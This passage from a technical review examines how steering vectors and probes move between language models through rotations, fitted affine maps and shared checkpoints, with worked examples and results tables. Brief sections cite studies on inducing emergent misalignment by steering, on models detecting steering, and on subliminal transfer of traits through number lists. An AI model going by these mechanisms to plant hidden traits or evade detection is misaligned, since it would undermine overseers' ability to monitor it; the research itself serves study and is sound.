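where b is an activation in the target seed and a is the matching activation in the source. This map runs from the target to the source, which is the direction he needed for applying the source's autoencoder to the target's activations. A steering vector has to travel the other way, so it needs the inverse map. The inverse of an orthogonal matrix is its transpose, and the vector to add is vRᵀ.

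The table covers the four possible conventions.

| Activations stored as | R fitted so that | Vector to add to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Rows | target × R ≈ source | vRᵀ |
| Rows | source × R ≈ target | vR |
| Columns | R × source ≈ target | Rv |
| Columns | R × target ≈ source | Rᵀv |

McCann's fit is in the top row. He multiplies activations on the right by his matrix R, but doing the same to v rotates it the wrong way. The correct product is Rv with v as a column, or equivalently vRᵀ with v as a row. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses the convention in the second row, so there the source vector is multiplied by R itself. Murphy and Brostow use the one in the third row.

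Rotating a steering vector the wrong way can reverse its sign. Suppose the target's activations are the source's after a quarter turn anticlockwise, so that (x, y) becomes (−y, x). A source vector of (1, 0) should then become (0, 1) in the target. The map fitted from target to source is a quarter turn clockwise, and applying it to the source vector gives (0, −1), the opposite of the correct vector.

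For a uniformly random rotation at width 512, the wrongly rotated vector is nearly at right angles to the correct one. It would have almost no on-target effect, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the rotation account had failed. To avoid this, the researcher can apply the same operation to centred source activations held out from the fit and check that they land near the matching target activations. The steering vector needs no centring, because subtracting one mean from another already removes any constant offset.

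## Moving a vector unchanged between related models

A copied steering vector is more likely to keep its meaning when one model was made by further training the other than when the two were trained separately from different seeds. Such pairs include two checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from one training run, or a base model, trained only to predict text, and a chat model fine-tuned from it. The later model starts with all of the earlier model's internal directions, and further training may change them only a little.

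### Two checkpoints of one training run

McCann compared seed 1 of Pythia-70m at step 3,000, about 2% of the way through training, with the finished model at step 143,000. At layer 3, a sparse autoencoder had an explained variance of 0.907 on activations from its own checkpoint and −0.86 on activations from the other. A fitted rotation raised the second figure to 0.73. This rotation's distance from the identity was 16.81, compared with about 32 for rotations between seeds.

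By the distance formula given earlier, the average cosine between a vector and its rotated image is 1 − 16.81²/1024, or about 0.72.

If the checkpoints were exact rotated copies of each other and a steering vector pointed along the gradient of its target behaviour, the copied vector would keep 72% of its effect on average. Individual vectors could keep much more or much less, because a rotation that turns every direction by 44° gives the same average as one that leaves 371 directions in place and rotates the other 141 at random.

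The drift is about half the distance of a random rotation from the identity, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.75 because the formula squares the distance. McCann describes this as about half of the volume of SO(d), the group of rotations in d dimensions, but practically none of the group lies this close to the identity. The trace here is about 371, while a random rotation's trace is rarely more than 3 from zero.

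The rotation between checkpoints is smaller than the one between seeds, yet it restores less of the reconstruction (0.73, compared with 0.85 to 0.99 between finished seeds). One likely reason is that the model learned a lot after step 3,000 that no rotation can reproduce. Noise in the fit could also make the average cosine an underestimate. In the toy model, the two checkpoints came from much later in training, and the distance was only 2.9 to 3.0 at the late sites, which implies an average cosine of 0.93.

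These tests measure reconstruction, and McCann did not move a steering vector between checkpoints. He calls the Pythia comparison a single data point because it covers one layer of one seed. A more direct test would be to build a sentiment vector at several checkpoints, copy each one into the finished model, and see whether the signed effect is larger for vectors from checkpoints closer to the finished model.

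### Difference-of-means vectors in base and fine-tuned models

In *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) copied vectors from instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters into the corresponding base models. Each vector represented a format instruction, such as answering in lowercase. It was the mean activation at the end of requests that included the instruction, minus the mean for the same requests without it.

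The copied vectors made both base models follow instructions more often, whether or not the prompt also stated the instructions. In the smaller base model, they worked better than the model's own vectors. A brevity vector from the tuned 9-billion-parameter model also shortened the base model's answers, and adding it at greater strength shortened them further.

A copied vector can outperform the target model's own if the source model represents the property more clearly, as the researchers expected instruction-tuned models to do. The steering strength may also have differed, because for format instructions the method sets the coefficient separately for each input, so that the activation's projection onto the vector reaches its average value on prompts with the instruction. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the quality of the direction.

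Stolfo and colleagues found a sign reversal within single models. They built vectors from instructions to avoid a particular word, and adding such a vector made the word more likely. An instruction to avoid a word has to mention it, so the vector may have mostly represented the word itself. They solved the problem by subtracting a vector for including the word instead. If they had tested the original vector only in another model, they could easily have mistaken the reversal for a failure of transfer.

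Another way to get a steering vector is to run the same prompts through both models and subtract the base model's mean activation from the fine-tuned model's. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reproduces emergent misalignment by adding this vector to the base model without changing its weights. Emergent misalignment occurs when fine-tuning on a narrow task makes a model behave badly in unrelated areas.

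Subtracting the base model's mean activation from the fine-tuned model's only makes sense if the two models share their coordinates. If the fine-tuned model were a copy of the base model with its activations rotated by a matrix R, the two would behave identically, but the difference would be (R − I)μ, where μ is the base model's mean activation. This vector is nonzero unless R leaves μ unchanged, and for a random R it would typically be about 1.4 times as long as μ. Successful steering with such a difference vector is therefore some evidence that fine-tuning has left the coordinates largely unchanged.

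Fine-tuning can still change how a model responds to a direction. *Steering Awareness* (2025) studied a model fine-tuned to detect when someone is steering it. In both the base and the fine-tuned model, an affine map (a matrix plus a constant vector) predicted fairly well how an injected vector changes through the layers, with cosines of 0.79 and 0.83 between prediction and result. But the two maps' outputs pointed in different directions. Injecting the base model's predicted change into the fine-tuned model did not trigger detection, while injecting the fine-tuned model's own predicted change did. The effect was lost but not reversed, and the injected vector was not a difference of means.

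### Trained vectors exchanged within model families

The most systematic exchange of vectors between related models used trained vectors instead of differences of means. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) froze a model's weights and trained one vector per layer, starting from zero, using reinforcement learning with a reward for correct answers to maths problems. They then added all of one model's vectors to another model of the same width and depth.

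The models were base, instruction-tuned and maths versions of Qwen2.5 at two sizes, and base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1. The table gives the normalised gain, which is the rise in accuracy from the donor's vectors divided by the rise from the recipient's own. Accuracy is averaged over six maths benchmarks.

| Recipient | Base donor | Instruction-tuned donor | Maths donor |
|---|---|---|---|
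| Qwen2.5-1.5B, base | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, instruction-tuned | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, maths | 0.36 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.55 | 1.00 | −0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, maths | 0.32 | 0.05 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 1.00 | 0.28 | No such model |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.74 | 1.00 | No such model |

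Thirteen of the 14 transfers had a positive gain, and the median gain was 0.34. The gain of 0.05 is within the noise, since accuracy rose from 14.3% to 15.8% and each figure has an uncertainty of nearly 2 points.

The maths model's vectors lowered the instruction-tuned 7B model's average accuracy by only one point, from 35.8% to 34.8%. The ratio of −0.34 makes this drop look larger because the instruction-tuned model's own vectors raised its accuracy by only 3.1 points. The drop exceeded the reported variation between evaluation runs, but accuracy fell on four benchmarks and rose on two. The vectors' effect may be reversed in this model, or they may disturb it more generally. Subtracting them would help to distinguish the two, because it should raise accuracy if the effect is reversed.

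Some of the apparent asymmetry between donors also arises because each transfer is scored as a fraction of the gain the recipient gets from its own vectors. In the 1.5B models, the base model's vectors gave the instruction-tuned model 0.94 of that gain, while the reverse transfer reached only 0.38. The two transfers raised accuracy by similar amounts, 9.8 and 8.5 points, but the base model had more to gain, since its own vectors added 22.2 points.

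Whether a transfer worked could depend on the prompt format. When the instruction-tuned Llama used the base model's prompt format, the base model's vectors raised its accuracy from 3.3% to 17.0%. With a different format, its accuracy was 11.8% without the vectors and 11.7% with them. The instruction-tuned model's weights were the same in both tests, so a rotation between the models can't explain the difference. Part of the gain with the base model's format may have come from restoring performance that the model had lost because the format was unfamiliar.

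Some of what transferred may have been a preference for certain opening words. Sinii and colleagues also trained a vector for only the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and it mainly promoted "To" as the first word of the answer. Appending "To" to the prompt without steering gave about three quarters of that vector's gain. Only the final normalisation and the unembedding matrix come after the last layer, so a vector like this needs little more than similar output weights to work in another model. The exchange experiments steered every layer at once and did not measure how much each layer's vector contributed.

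### Steering and text from different models

In subliminal learning, a teacher model with a trait, such as a love of cats, writes lists of numbers, and a related student model fine-tuned on those lists acquires the trait. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) explains this as the student learning a steering vector.

They computed the student's vector by subtracting the original model's mean activation from the fine-tuned student's on the same prompts. Adding this vector to the original model made it express the trait more often. In one version, where they had also fine-tuned the teacher, the vector reproduced 58% of the student's preference. This is another case where a difference of means between two related models works in the ancestor.

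They also compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, which come from different developers, but did not move vectors between them. For each of ten traits, they built a vector in each model, added it to that same model, and measured whether this made trait-related text from either model more likely. Steering most reliably raised the likelihood of the model's own text. Adding OLMo's vectors to OLMo made Qwen's number lists less likely and had no effect on Qwen's ordinary text about the traits.

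This experiment didn't transfer a vector between models, so it doesn't show how an OLMo vector would affect Qwen. The higher loss on Qwen's numbers suggests that a trait leaves different traces in the two models' number lists. It is not a reversal in the sign of a vector's effect.

With two related models, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and OLMo-3-7B-Think, steering helped in all four combinations of text and steered model. On ordinary text, steering the Instruct model lowered its loss by 61.3% on its own outputs and by 57.3% on the Think model's. The reductions across the two models were smaller on number lists but still positive.

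Subliminal learning itself required more than a shared design or family name. A student that started from Qwen2.5-7B named cats as its favourite animal 67.7% of the time after training on number lists from a Qwen2.5-7B teacher with a preference for cats, up from 2.0% before training. In students of four other Qwen2.5 sizes, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

Some students of an unrelated teacher showed less of the teacher's preference after training than before. Qwen named tigers 8.4% of the time before training on number lists from an OLMo teacher that favored tigers, and 2.6% afterwards. This drop is not necessarily an inversion, because training on any list of numbers might lower the rate. Students trained on OLMo's neutral lists would provide the right comparison.

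### Shared input and output weights, or a shared interior?

Successful transfers between related models fit McCann's rule, because a base model and its fine-tuned version have similar input and output weights. But their interior weights are also similar, which could explain the transfer on its own. Stolfo and colleagues cite earlier evidence that instruction tuning changes the weights very little.

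The argument about shared embeddings also applies to the layers. If a rotated copy of a model has the same layer input matrix as the original, then

$$W_{\text{in}}R^\top = W_{\text{in}}$$

so R must leave in place every direction that the layer reads. In McCann's toy model, each feed-forward network reads the 64 dimensions of the residual stream through 256 neurons. If the neurons' input vectors span all 64 dimensions, a single unchanged layer fixes every direction, even if the models share no input or output weights.

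Researchers could distinguish between the two explanations by copying one vector into four kinds of target model. The table shows the expected on-target effect if only one set of weights preserves the directions.

| Target model | If only input and output weights matter | If only interior weights matter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuned version of the source | Positive | Positive |
| Source's input and output weights, frozen, with a new interior trained from a random start | Positive | Near zero, with either sign |
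| Source's interior, frozen, with new input and output weights trained from a random start | Near zero, with either sign | Positive |
| Separately trained seed | Near zero, with either sign | Near zero, with either sign |

Both sets of weights may be sufficient, and if so, the vector should work in the first three targets. The algebra already gives good reason to expect the vector to work in the target with the frozen interior, so the target with a new interior is the most informative. It tests whether shared input and output weights are enough when the layers have no common history.

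McCann's main group of toy models has this design, but its small vocabulary can fix only some of the directions. Repeating the design with several new seeds of Pythia-70m would test the prediction that an ordinary vocabulary leaves almost no directions free to rotate. The experiment would need the same signed measure and comparison vectors as the test of rotated vectors described earlier.

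## Moving a vector through a fitted map between models

Language models from different developers share no training history and often differ in width, so researchers cannot simply copy a steering vector from one into another. Instead, they fit a map from the first model's activations to the second's and apply it to the vector. Fitting the map requires only ordinary text run through both models, with no examples of the steered behaviour. In published tests, mapped vectors usually shift behaviour in the intended direction but more weakly than the target model's own vectors, and some have no visible effect.

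### Orthogonal, linear and affine maps

To fit a map, researchers run both models on the same neutral texts and record an activation a in the source and b in the target for each text. An affine map predicts one from the other:

$$b \approx Fa + c$$

F is a matrix and c is a fixed offset vector. A linear map has no offset. An orthogonal map, which Procrustes fitting produces, also restricts F so that it cannot stretch or shear the activations.

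If the source has width d_A and the target d_B, F has d_B rows and d_A columns, so the widths need not match. If they differ, part of the larger model's space has no counterpart in the smaller one. Gemma 2 2B has width 2,304 and Gemma 2 9B has width 3,584. A map from the smaller model reaches at most 2,304 dimensions of the larger one. A map in the other direction must send at least 1,280 dimensions to zero, which removes any part of a steering vector that lies in them.

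Sadeghi and Becker fitted F and c by ridge regression, which minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty on large entries in F. They used 12,800 texts made from Wikipedia sentences and fitted a separate map in each direction. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, trained both maps together, with a penalty whenever one map failed to undo the other.

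### Why the offset cancels

An affine map sends the average of a set of points to the average of their images. The source means μ₁ and μ₀, for texts with and without the property, therefore become Fμ₁ + c and Fμ₀ + c. Their difference is

$$(F\mu_1 + c) - (F\mu_0 + c) = F(\mu_1-\mu_0) = F\,\Delta\mu$$

The offset is needed to map an activation but should be omitted when mapping a difference between activations. Sadeghi and Becker omit it, as do Chen and colleagues.

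Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, give a different formula. They compute a difference of means v in the source and write the mapped vector as Fv + c. A small example shows what the extra term can do. Let the source have width 2 and the target width 3, with

$$F = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad c=\begin{pmatrix}-5\\4\\1\end{pmatrix}$$

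| | Source | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Mean without the property | (1, 2) | (−4, 6, 2) |
| Mean with the property | (3, 2) | (−2, 6, 4) |
| Difference of means | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 2) |
| Difference of means, offset added | | (−3, 4, 3) |

Suppose the log-odds of the target behaviour equal the first entry of the target model's activation. The correct vector, (2, 0, 2), raises the log-odds, but the vector that includes the offset lowers them, so the formula reverses the steering effect even though the two models match perfectly.

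The error also depends on the length of the source vector, which is arbitrary. Multiplying v by 10 before mapping gives (15, 4, 21) with the offset included, and this vector does raise the log-odds. A source vector of zero, which represents no property, maps to c. Least squares sets c to the target's mean activation minus the mapped mean of the source, so c reflects where typical activations lie rather than the property. The offset does little harm if it is short compared with Fv. Bello and colleagues report successful steering, so the offset probably did not dominate in their models.

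The cancellation also requires the map to be affine. If f is nonlinear, f(a + v) − f(a) depends on a, so the image of a single source vector varies with the activation.

### Mapping a probe

A probe assigns a score to an activation, w · a in the source model. To use it in the target, one has to express the source activation in terms of the target's, which takes the reverse map, a ≈ Gb + c′:

$$w\cdot a \approx w\cdot(Gb + c') = (G^\top w)\cdot b + w\cdot c'$$

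The target's probe is therefore Gᵀw. The last term adds the same constant to every score and leaves the AUROC unchanged.

The two rules differ whenever the map stretches some directions more than others. Suppose the map doubles an activation's first entry and leaves the second unchanged. The steering vector (1, 1) becomes (2, 1), because any change to the first entry in the source is twice as large in the target. The probe (1, 1) becomes (0.5, 1), because halving the weight on the first entry offsets the doubling. The source activations (3, 4) and (4, 3) both score 7 with the original probe. The map sends them to (6, 4) and (8, 3), which still score 7 with the correct probe but would score 16 and 19 with (2, 1).

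For a rotation R, the reverse map is Rᵀ, whose transpose is R. Both rules therefore give Rw, so someone who has worked only with rotations could easily miss the difference between them.

In all 12 of Sadeghi and Becker's comparisons, moving a difference of means by the probe rule gave a weaker steering effect than the correct rule. For truthfulness vectors from Gemma, using the wrong rule was enough to turn a positive effect slightly negative. The effect fell from 0.62 of the target's own to −0.13 in Llama, and from 0.69 to −0.03 in Qwen.

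### Twelve transfers between three model families

The 12 comparisons cover truthfulness and sentiment in the six ordered pairs of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B-it. The table gives each mapped direction's performance as a fraction of that of the target model's own direction. For probes, performance is the amount by which AUROC exceeds 0.5. For steering, it is the on-target effect of the difference-of-means vector, with the mapped vector and the target's own vector scaled to produce the same KL divergence on neutral sentences.

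| Source → target | Truthfulness, probe | Truthfulness, steering | Sentiment, probe | Sentiment, steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama → Qwen | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.93 |
| Llama → Gemma | 0.89 | 0.44 | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| Qwen → Llama | 0.83 | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Qwen → Gemma | 0.88 | 0.53 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Llama | 0.91 | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Gemma → Qwen | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.81 |

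Probes kept 81% to 91% of their performance, and steering kept less than probing in 11 of the 12 cases. No steering effect changed sign.

Sadeghi and Becker decided before the experiment to count a fraction of at least 0.8 as strong sharing and one below 0.5 as weak. By that rule, only the Llama to Gemma pair for truthfulness shares a probe but not steering. Two sentiment pairs, both into Qwen, share the probe and steering. The other nine pairs are inconclusive because their steering fractions lie between the thresholds.

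Part of the gap between probing and steering also comes from how probing is scored. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a probe with a score near 1 can lose much of its separation between the groups while its AUROC barely changes. The mapped probes kept only 65% to 79% of their separation as measured by d′, the difference between the group means divided by the spread within the groups. They still did better than steering in nine of the 12 cases. All 12 cases involve the same three models, so a peculiarity of one model would affect eight of them.

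Some of the steering loss may come from the maps. They explained 48% to 70% of the variance in the target model's activations on neutral text, but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. A map fitted on more relevant text might transfer the vectors better.

An orthogonal map moved probes about as well as the ridge maps in 10 cases and less well in the two sentiment transfers into Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker did not steer with the orthogonal map, so their results don't show whether a rotation is enough to move a difference-of-means vector from one model family to another. Murphy and Brostow's fitted rotations did work, however, for directions that promote single words.

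### A negative cosine with a positive effect

A mapped vector can steer the target model even when its cosine with the target's own difference of means is near zero or negative, so a low cosine is not a reliable sign that the transfer will fail. In the two sentiment transfers into Gemma, the cosines were −0.17 from Llama and −0.02 from Qwen, yet the mapped vectors had 72% and 70% of the effect of Gemma's own vector.

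Gemma's own difference-of-means vector barely detects sentiment. Most of its length apparently lies along directions unrelated to sentiment, and the mapped vectors point away from those directions. When Sadeghi and Becker corrected the vectors for variation within each group, the cosines were positive, as high as 0.50 for vectors mapped from Llama and 0.64 for those mapped from Qwen. A negative cosine between two difference-of-means vectors is therefore poor evidence of a sign reversal, and the steering effect has to be measured.

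### Steering a model into another language

Chen and colleagues moved vectors between Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B using a map fitted on web text. Each vector was the mean activation on tokens of one European language minus the mean on English tokens, taken from paired parliamentary texts and scaled to length 1. They gave the steered model 163 English prompts and counted the replies in the vector's language. Without steering, at most about 1% of replies were in that language.

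The table shows seven of the 20 languages.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| French | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| Swedish | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.79 | 0.31 |
| Greek | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.04 |
| Czech | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Bulgarian | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Latvian | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

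German vectors transferred almost perfectly in both directions. For Bulgarian, Czech, Estonian, Slovak and Slovenian, each model's own vector worked moderately well in that model, but transfer failed in both directions. No mapped vector for these languages produced the intended language in more than 2% of replies.

The vectors lost their effect in these failures, but a reversal would have gone undetected because the unsteered model almost never answers in Bulgarian. A vector that made Bulgarian less likely would leave the count of Bulgarian answers at zero. Measuring the probability of Bulgarian tokens would distinguish a vector that does nothing from one that has the opposite effect.

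Languages that were more frequent in the web text tended to transfer better. This may be because errors on a rare language such as Bulgarian add little to the total error, so the map can fit that language poorly. But the models were also trained on less Bulgarian and may represent it less similarly. Refitting the map with more text in the rare languages would help separate the two explanations, because it should correct only the errors caused by a poor fit.

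The French results are odd because the 9B model's own vector worked in only 9% of replies, while the one mapped from the 2B model worked in 69%. Italian, Dutch and Portuguese show the same pattern. The 9B model's French vector was still meaningful, because after mapping it worked in 77% of the 2B model's replies. A badly chosen dose in the 9B model could produce this pattern, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm it.

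Such cases also distort the ratio of mapped to native performance, so the raw rates are more informative. Chen and colleagues limit this ratio to between 0 and 1 and define 0/0 as 0. Latvian in the 9B model therefore counts as a failed transfer, though the native vector had no effect to match. Romanian in the same model counts as a perfect transfer, though the native vector produced no Romanian replies and the mapped vector produced only one.

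Vectors for following format instructions transferred less well than the language vectors. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because they took the activations just after special chat markers, which never occur in the web text used to fit the map. The vectors also came from few examples, about ten pairs for some instructions.

### Correlation across questions

Bello and colleagues mapped vectors from Gemma 2 2B into Gemma 2 9B and tested them on multiple-choice questions from the suite that Tan and colleagues used. For each question, they computed the log-odds of the target answer with the 9B model's own vector and with the mapped one. The two sets were highly correlated across questions and differed little, which they take as evidence that the mapped vectors work about as well as the 9B model's own.

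The correlation is weak evidence of transfer, because much of it may come from differences in the questions' unsteered log-odds. Suppose three questions have unsteered log-odds of −3, 0 and 3. If the native vector raises each by 0.5 and the mapped vector lowers each by 0.5, the two sets of steered log-odds are still perfectly correlated, even though the effect has reversed. The low average error supports transfer only if the native effect is large compared with that error. Subtracting the unsteered log-odds would isolate the steering effects, so their signs could be compared.

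They also describe independent work by Oozeer and colleagues (2025), *Activation space interventions can be transferred between large language models*. By their account, that study mainly used a nonlinear autoencoder as the map, fitted it on the same data that defined the steering vectors, and found mixed or negative results for affine maps. Fitting on the same data might make the map more accurate for those vectors, but the result would be weaker evidence about whether a map fitted on neutral text is enough.

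### Anchor prompts as a shared coordinate system

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) move a vector between models without fitting a regression. They run every model on the same 300 prompts, called anchors, then subtract the model's mean activation from each anchor activation and scale the result to length 1. They describe a source vector by its 300 dot products with the source model's anchor activations. To rebuild the vector in the target model, they multiply each of the target's anchor activations by the corresponding dot product and add up the results.

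With a single source model, the two steps together are a linear map:

$$v_{\text{target}} = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{300}\hat b_i\,\hat a_i^{\top}\Big)v$$

where â_i and b̂_i are the two models' activations on anchor i. Apart from the scaling, this is the matrix from which Procrustes fitting starts. Procrustes replaces its singular values with 1, while the anchor method keeps them, so it favours directions along which the anchors vary strongly in both models.

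Kim and Han used difference-of-means vectors for ten properties and averaged the descriptions from several source models. For Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, descriptions of the same property had an average cosine of 0.79. Gemma's average cosine with those four was 0.19, and some of its directions pointed the opposite way. These differences do not establish that steering would reverse, as the sentiment transfers into Gemma show.

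They then built vectors for Mistral from the other four models. The vectors moved sentiment and emotion in the intended direction, while a random vector had almost no effect. For social bias, the response did not change steadily with steering strength, but the same was true of Mistral's own vector. Kim and Han also report successful transfer for refusal, as do Bello and colleagues.

### Random vectors sent through the same map

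Kim and Han compared their mapped vectors with a random unit vector applied directly to the target model. This shows that steering in an arbitrary direction isn't enough, but a map doesn't produce arbitrary directions and may send very different source vectors to nearly the same one.

The matrix from the earlier Procrustes example shows the effect:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&-8\\2&0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.71\\0.71\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}-5.7\\1.4\end{pmatrix}$$

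The input lies at 45° to both axes, but the output is 14° from the horizontal axis. Half of all random inputs end up within 14° of that axis, compared with 16% of vectors drawn at random in the target model. If the horizontal axis affects sentiment, most vectors sent through this map will affect sentiment too, whatever they represented in the source model.

Real maps seem to have this property. Sadeghi and Becker shuffled the source's labels, computed a difference of means that represented no property, and mapped it. Depending on the pair and property, the 95th percentile of its cosine with the target's own vector was as high as 0.66. Independent random vectors in a space with several thousand dimensions rarely have a cosine above 0.05. Sadeghi and Becker used the shuffled-label vectors only to compare cosines, but steering with them would be a much stronger test than steering with random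 vectors.

A suitable control would therefore send many random or shuffled-label vectors through the same map, rescale them to the same dose, and measure the signed effect of each. For random vectors, the average effect should be near zero at small doses, because r and −r are equally likely and the map sends them to opposite vectors. Wrongly adding the offset c can move this average away from zero, because every mapped vector then contains c. The spread of the effects shows how often a control matches the mapped sentiment vector by chance. If a tenth of the controls raise the log-odds as much as the sentiment vector does, its success could easily be luck.

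How much this control matters depends on the measure. A random push can easily shift the log-odds between two answers, but it is unlikely to make a model answer in fluent German, so Chen and colleagues' best results are convincing without it. Sadeghi and Becker's results for their "unknown" vector are harder to interpret. On questions where Qwen's wrong answers varied, its own vector raised "I don't know" replies by 30 percentage points, and a random direction raised them by 9, or 30% as much. Across the six pairs of models, the mapped vectors achieved 30% to 79% of the gain from the target model's own vector. At the low end, it is unclear whether the map carried anything specific to the property.

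### Which layers to connect

A map connects one layer of the source model to one layer of the target, and researchers choose these layers in different ways. Sadeghi and Becker used layers at the same relative depth, about 44% of the way through each model. Chen and colleagues fixed the layer in the smaller model and chose the layer in the larger one whose activations correlated best with it. For Gemma, both layers were about three quarters of the way through. Kim and Han chose the layers where the directions for the same property agreed most across models. This method appears to use labelled examples from every model, including the one treated as new, and it makes a high cosine more likely.

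*Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huang and colleagues (2025), who studied how concepts transfer between models, fitted linear maps for individual pairs of layers and treated the choice of pair as a setting to tune. Researchers who choose the pair by its steering effect need to report the effect on new prompts, because the best of many pairs will look good partly by chance.

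Sudakov and colleagues used a map that learns which layers correspond. For each prompt, their method predicts every target layer from a weighted mixture of all the source layers. They compared it with relative-depth pairing in 42 ordered pairs of seven models with 1 to 8 billion weights. When mapping from smaller to larger models, the mapped activation was closest to the target's activation for the same prompt 81% of the time, up from 69% with relative-depth pairing. The learned mixtures mostly followed relative depth but drew on a band of neighbouring layers, and keeping only the strongest source layer made the results much worse.

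Activation matching improved more than performance on downstream tasks did. When probes trained to detect hallucinations in smaller models were applied to activations mapped from larger ones, their average AUROC was 0.658 with the learned layers and 0.654 with layers matched by relative depth, a difference within the noise. In the other two size groups, the gain was about 0.03. The learned map also transferred refusal steering better than relative depth did. Its weights depend on the prompt, so it is not affine, and the same source vector can map to different vectors for different prompts.

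Even a perfectly mapped vector will have little effect at a layer where steering doesn't work. Llama's own truthfulness vector shifted the margin between true and false answers by 0.46 nats at layer 10 but only 0.01 at layer 28. A weak result for a mapped vector at layer 28 would therefore not be evidence for or against the map's accuracy.

### Resetting the dose

The source model's coefficient rarely suits the target model. At the layers Sadeghi and Becker used, typical activations had a length of about 10 in Llama, 40 in Qwen and 40,000 in Gemma, so a vector long enough to overwhelm Llama's activations would be negligible in Gemma.

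An exact affine map would give FΔμ the right length as well as the right direction, but fitted maps tend to shorten vectors. Suppose a source coordinate and its counterpart in the target each have a standard deviation of 1 on neutral text, and their correlation is 0.5. The best linear prediction of the target value multiplies the source value by 0.5, so a difference of 2 between the group means becomes 1, even if the target's own difference is also 2.

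Rescaling the mapped vector corrects its length but not its direction. If two coordinates have correlations of 0.9 and 0.3, the map turns the source vector (1, 1) into (0.9, 0.3), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the intended direction. The map shifts the vector towards the coordinates it predicts well. An orthogonal map does not shorten the vector, but it cannot represent real differences in scale between the models.

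Sadeghi and Becker rescale the mapped vector to length 1 and set its strength using a KL divergence budget on neutral text, which they take from the target's own difference of means. Chen and colleagues set each activation's component along the vector to the average for text in the desired language, recomputed in the target. Both procedures therefore need labelled texts for the target, and anyone with those texts could compute the target's own vector without the map. A method for a target without labelled examples would have to set the strength another way, such as with a KL budget fixed in advance.

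The 0.44 ratio for truthfulness from Llama to Gemma comes from a single dose, so the mapped vector might reach the full effect at a larger dose, or it might never reach it.

### Accurate maps that carry no behaviour

The usual score for a map is the share of variance it explains in the target's activations, but a map with a high score can still lose a particular vector completely. If the activations have a total variance of 1,000 and the direction for Bulgarian accounts for 1, a map that loses only that direction and reproduces everything else exactly explains 99.9% of the variance.

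What matters for a steering vector is whether the errors differ between the two groups of texts. Let e be the prediction error, so that b = Fa + c + e. Averaging within each group and subtracting gives

$$\Delta\mu_{\text{target}} = F\,\Delta\mu_{\text{source}} + (\bar e_1 - \bar e_0)$$

The mapped vector differs from the target model's own vector by exactly the difference between the map's average errors on the two groups, so errors with the same average in both groups cancel, however large they are.

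Sadeghi and Becker's results show that a map's overall fit poorly predicts how well steering transfers. Their two maps into Gemma fitted neutral text best, explaining 69% to 70% of the variance, but produced the weakest truthfulness steering, at 0.44 and 0.53 of the effect of Gemma's own vector. Those two maps also had the best fit on truthfulness texts.

Chen and colleagues' maps show another way a good fit can mislead. They ran text through the early layers of Gemma 2 2B, mapped the activations into the 9B model, and used its later layers to predict the next token. The average loss was 3.28, worse than for either the 2B model alone (2.52) or the 9B model alone (2.36). When they mapped the same activations back into the 2B model, the loss was 2.53, almost the same as for the 2B model alone. The mapped activations therefore kept nearly all the information that the 2B model's later layers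 use, but the 9B model's later layers could not use it as well. Chen and colleagues had trained the maps to undo each other, which favours a successful round trip but does not guarantee that the target model can use the mapped activations.
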